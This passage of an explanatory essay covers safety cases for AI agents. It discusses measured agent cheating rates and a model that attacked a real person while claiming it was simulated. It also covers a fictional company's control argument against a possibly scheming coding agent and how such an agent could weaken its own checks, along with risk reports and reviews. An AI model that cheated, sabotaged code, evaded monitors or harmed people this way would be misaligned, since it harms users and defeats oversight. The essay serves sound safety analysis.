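Järviniemi and colleagues still want testers to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. In the original incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while claiming, often for poor reasons, that the person was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fictional, though many human programmers keep one. OpenAI has also found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, models reasoned that they were in a simulation. A model that does harm only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore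 still harm real people.

### Cheating rates and severe harm

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate was 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times.

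A company choosing an agent for routine work should take these measurements seriously, because one model's rate was nearly 80 times another's on the same tests, a gap far too large for chance to explain. But an average doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario could expect cheating in roughly 20% of runs.

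The harm also varies. In an example that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is annoying and perhaps expensive, but hardly a catastrophe. To get from a cheating rate to a rate of severe harm, one has to multiply by the share of cheats that are severe:

rate of severe harm = rate of cheating × share of cheats that cause severe harm.

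Nobody has measured the second factor, the share of cheats that cause severe harm. If one in 100 of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheats caused severe harm in some workplace, that harm would occur about once in 12,500 runs. If one in a million did, it would occur about once in 125 million runs. A model that cheats more often could even be safer in this respect. For example, a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs but does severe harm in only one cheat in 100,000 would be safer than a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and does severe harm in one cheat in 100.

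There is some reason to expect the two factors to rise together. Cawley (2026) takes this view in a headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research from August in which Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a bad sign, but a low one is weaker evidence of safety, because 25 scenarios of ordinary work can't show what an agent would do in a situation that comes up once in a million runs, especially if the agent has much more to gain.

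## How a safety case supports a low rate, and how to check it

Tests alone can't show that an error rate is low enough when the possible harm is severe, so developers have to combine test results with other facts, such as what the system can access and what would stop it. A safety case arranges these as a tree, with a claim about the error rate at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

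In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through such a tree for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The tree's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

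### Dividing up the allowance

RobotCorp divides the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes of harm. Scheming here means the agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's intentions.

| Cause of harm | Highest probability over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
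| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The parts must add up to no more than the total because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

This is true whether or not the events are independent. If two branches overlap, the sum overstates the risk. Gaps are more dangerous because the sum leaves out their risk. For example, if a criminal tricks the agent into making a mistake, the groups working on malice and on mistakes might each leave that scenario to the other, so neither figure would include it. RobotCorp's rule is to put each scenario in the branch of its dominant cause, but nobody has tested the rule on such mixed cases.

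The draft next splits scheming into two routes but gives a number to only one. A scheming agent could hurt people through the robots' code or by acting on the company's own systems, for instance by diverting money to pay for computing power. RobotCorp gives the first route 1 in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming. If the second route also got 1 in 40,000, the allowances for scheming, malice and mistakes would add up to 1 in 8,000 and the top claim would no longer follow. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled this split. They also leave malice and mistakes, which have three quarters of the total allowance, to separate safety cases.

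Barrett and colleagues list as an open flaw that nobody derived the top number, 1 in 10,000, from anything. The period is also slightly misleading, because the agent works for three months but harm counts over the lifetime of the robots. A fault that the agent writes in March could injure somebody ten years later, so three months without harm would do little to confirm the claim.

### Multiplying safeguards

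Independence matters once a developer starts multiplying. RobotCorp plans to check the agent's code before adding it to the product, and to give the robots physical limits that software can't override. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent attempts one act of sabotage in the three months, the checks miss 1% of attempts, and the physical limits fail to prevent harm from 2% of the bad code that gets through. The chance of harm is then

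0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000, which is within the allowance for scheming. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that defeats both safeguards together, the chance rises to about 1 in 8,300, nearly five times the allowance.

An AI agent can create such shared weaknesses. It may write some of the tests its own code must pass. If it also helps to build the checking tools, they could all miss the same errors, and five tools would then catch no more than one would. RobotCorp would count a tool as independent only if the agent had no part in making it.

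The same arithmetic can be done in reverse to find how much evidence is needed. With the figures above, the checks must miss no more than 1.25% of attempts. By the rule of three, the company could establish this with 95% confidence by planting 240 pieces of sabotage and catching them all. If it assumed the agent was certain to attempt sabotage, it would need to plant and catch 2,400.

The planted sabotage would have to be very good, because Barrett and colleagues want the checks to work against an opponent who writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many harmless-looking changes. RobotCorp might need another AI to produce such sabotage.

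Almost none of this evidence exists yet, and most entries for it are marked "to be gathered". Barrett and colleagues changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund the missing safeguards and tests, and they don't argue that the agent is safe to use. An unfinished safety case can reasonably support a decision about funding.

### Four kinds of argument

RobotCorp's safety case relies mostly on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, and they distinguish it from three others.

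| Argument | What the developer has to show | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards | Testers didn't bring out everything it can do |
| Control | The safeguards would stop it | The safeguards have a gap that nobody noticed |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but wouldn't | It is waiting for a better opportunity |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers are wrong |

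They expect developers to move down the list as AI becomes more capable. The debate-based safety case for a research agent is largely a trustworthiness argument, since it depends on training the agent to be honest. RobotCorp instead assumes that its agent has bad goals, so it doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's motives, but its safeguards have to work against an agent that is trying to get around them.

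Barrett and colleagues originally also used an inability argument from Google DeepMind, which had concluded that scheming by its model couldn't cause severe harm inside Google. They now expect to drop it. The argument relied on Google's own oversight, which RobotCorp doesn't get when it buys the model. Barrett and colleagues also take "severe" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. A customer who read only the conclusion could easily think it covered them.

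### Confidence in the number

A developer also has to judge how confident it can be in its top claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing a less ambitious rate can raise that confidence, because a weaker claim is easier to support.

They tried to calculate confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It depended on seven elements, such as the monitoring being quick enough and the evidence for this being relevant. With made-up but plausible confidences of between 60% and 90% in each, multiplying them gave 17% for the whole claim. To get 95%, each element would need

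0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%.

At 99.3% each, a safety case with 70 such elements would come out at only 61%.

Multiplication assumes that the elements are independent, but here the same team and budget might be responsible for several of them. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts, which is valid whether or not the elements are independent. In the example the doubts add to 150%, so this method guarantees no confidence.

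Both methods penalise thoroughness, because spelling out another assumption lowers the result even if the argument already depended on it. Assessors can adjust the figure by hand, but this makes it more subjective. Barrett and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that such numbers are more useful for comparing versions of a safety case than for deciding whether one is good enough. They also tried using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities, which could make the estimates easier to reproduce, though they could still be consistently wrong.

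A good safety case also lists its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. Both papers use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a claim counts as unsupported until someone has refuted its defeaters or explicitly accepted the remaining doubt. Until then, every claim that depends on it also counts as unsupported, even if other claims in the case have a high probability.

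In the cyberattack example, one defeater is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. Refuting it would raise confidence in the whole claim from 17% to 25%. Another is that managers might face pressure to keep the system online, and refuting that would raise confidence only to 20%. The first therefore deserves attention sooner, particularly if it is easier to investigate. RobotCorp lists 18 defeaters. One of the most serious is that employees may change how they work in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. Barrett and colleagues don't think more evidence or better arguments can remove this defeater.

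For executives who approve releases but may not have time to check the safety case, Barrett and colleagues suggest one diagram showing the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, how far independent experts agree, and the numerical confidence. They also recommend writing "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm", because people take more risks when they read the second version. Executives should also see the rate and the confidence separately.

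### When the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg combined the two numbers in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If an argument for a low risk might be flawed, the total risk is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. Then

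P(harm) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6.

The total risk is one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Halving that chance would halve the total, while lowering the stated risk to one in a trillion would hardly change it. Adding a second argument for the same conclusion could reduce the total further, to about two in a billion if both arguments had the same chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent.

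One of their examples of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

RobotCorp's target is vulnerable to the same problem. If the company were 95% confident in its 1 in 10,000 claim, and a flawed safety case meant a risk of 1 in 100, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,700.

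The formula doesn't justify dismissing every low estimate just because the argument for it might be flawed, since the risk can be low even if the argument is flawed. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake about a footbridge of a standard design, the bridge will probably still stand, as thousands like it have. New AI systems have no comparable record, so there is less reason to expect a low risk if the argument fails.

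### The space shuttle

Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, NASA's managers had little evidence for their very low estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

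Feynman compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed about once in 25 flights. He thought special care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials had argued that the chance of success on a crewed flight had to be close to 100%. They confused the threshold, which is the failure rate they could accept, with the rocket's actual failure rate.

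NASA's managers also treated a defeater as supporting evidence. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't intended the seals to erode at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the disaster couldn't settle the argument, since a shuttle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight would have had about a 79% chance of completing them all. When the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

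### What "very low" means in a company's risk report

AI companies mostly describe catastrophic risk in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned AI actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still called misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026, then raised its rating to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company's models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

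Anthropic changed the rating in response to bad news, which is a good sign, but outsiders can't tell whether its estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. Its stated reason fits the argument-error formula well, since a company that becomes less sure of its argument should raise its estimate of the total risk even if it finds no new way for a catastrophe to happen.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment across many situations, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One reader might read these as a 1% chance of misalignment and a 30% chance that the safeguards fail, for a combined risk of 0.3%. Another might read them as 5% and 45%, for a combined risk of 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

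The first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because seeing no severe misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model couldn't have hidden it, and monitoring can stop only the sabotage it detects. If the claim is wrong, severe misalignment is more likely to exist and the safeguards are more likely to fail, so those probabilities aren't independent and can't simply be multiplied.

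A company has to name the harm, the models, the period and a number before anyone can check its claim that a risk is "very low". For example, it could write that it is 90% confident that misaligned actions by its current models have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths within a year. It should also list the observations that would make it withdraw the claim. A wide range would be fine if the company is that uncertain.

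METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes a fuller version of the pilot's claim, that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of contributing significantly to a later catastrophe. This version replaces one undefined word with another, "significant".

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it thought several supporting claims were weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident is fair evidence that disasters aren't frequent, but only weak evidence about whether rare ones will happen.

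METR was more critical of a different part of Anthropic's February report, which rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic didn't adequately support this rating, though the rating could still be correct. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

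The terms of a review affect how much readers can rely on it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the review of automated research, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic removed. These terms are much better, because readers who see only the reviews a company allows can't know what the others contained.

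Preparing for outside review can also help a developer find incidents before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic discovered the fourth case of its models breaking into real systems while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

A safety case can also fail because a safeguard isn't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for contractors' chats with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. A safety case that relies on a filter therefore needs evidence that the filter is on, as well as evidence of how well it performs in tests.

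### Can anyone make a strong case in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies probably won't make very strong safety cases if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years. He put their chance of success below 20%. His standard was a total existential risk of around 0.25% over a company's lifetime.

Scheming is one of the main obstacles. Even with quite favourable evidence, Greenblatt might still think there was a 3% chance that the AI was scheming. Safeguards would then have to reduce the risk by another factor of 12. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a factor of ten would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive. Earlier AI systems could speed up the work, but somebody would first have to show that they weren't sabotaging it. The company would also need to protect its models from the best government hackers.

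This is a claim about what cannot be verified by a given deadline, and it depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed before the tests. Someone who estimated a 0.5% chance of scheming after favourable tests would only need safeguards to halve the risk.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they can't make a strong safety case, because a pause could last years while rivals carried on. He thinks a company that is more careful than its rivals may be right to continue. He is therefore more interested in tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, which might persuade people to act, than in tests that could only help complete a safety case.

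Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. In aerospace, they write, the argument that an engine is safe rests on careful decisions throughout its development as well as on tests. Many AI safety cases instead start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers haven't found anything too bad. Starting the safety case earlier could change the model itself, for example by leading developers to alter its training so that it learns less about making weapons. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that people write only to justify a decision they have already made.

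An early safety case can lead to a safer design. The first version of the RobotCorp case couldn't work, and trying to repair it led Barrett and colleagues to add safeguards on the robots themselves. But development decisions are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for engines. An engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade affects the chance of a fracture, but nobody can do the same for a change in training data and the chance of sabotage. AI developers would still need tests to find out whether their careful decisions had worked.

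Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to put AI systems "on trial" by reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They say that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally designed to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Somebody other than the developer should still try to prove the developer wrong, but outside experts can do this within an ordinary safety case by looking for defeaters.

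### Checking a safety case in order

A reader can check a safety case without rebuilding it. The order of the checks below matters, because even good evidence is of little use if nobody knows which failure it is about.

1. **Failure.** Look for bad outcomes that the definition leaves out. RobotCorp's excludes an accident that permanently disables one worker, unless it also costs more than $10 million.
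2. **Exposure.** Find the period and the number of copies. If 100 companies each used an agent like RobotCorp's, with an independent 1 in 10,000 risk every three months, the chance of at least one unacceptable harm in a year would be about 4%.
3. **Threshold.** Ask who chose it, whether they did so before seeing the results, and whether the people at risk had a say. Then check that the allowances for the separate causes add up to no more than the threshold.
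4. **Evidence.** For each number at the end of a branch, find out whether it comes from tests, past use or somebody's opinion. Check that there were enough tests for the rate, and count evidence that is still "to be gathered" as missing.
5. **Assumptions.** Pick the assumption that the most claims depend on and suppose it is false. Estimate the risk that would remain, put it into the argument-error formula with a rough chance of a flaw, and see whether the total still meets the threshold.
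6. **Independent review.** Find out what the reviewers saw and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. Check whether they endorsed the argument or only agreed with its conclusion, as METR did in part for Opus 4.6.
7. **Monitoring after release.** The harm itself should be too rare to watch for, so monitor what the safety case assumed. If RobotCorp assumed a 10% chance of one sabotage attempt in three months and caught two in the first week, its estimate would need revising even though nobody was hurt.
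8. **Withdrawal.** Look for a written rule that states what would end the deployment, who decides and how quickly they must act. RobotCorp's agent loses the right to add code to the product whenever the company changes the model, its supporting software or its permissions, and gets that right back only after new tests. If the company confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent, removes its recent code and checks the robots it has already sold, which may mean a recall. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep investigating after release and to revoke a system's certification if new evidence undermines its safety case. Managers may be reluctant to switch off a profitable product, so the decision should belong to someone whose pay doesn't depend on it.
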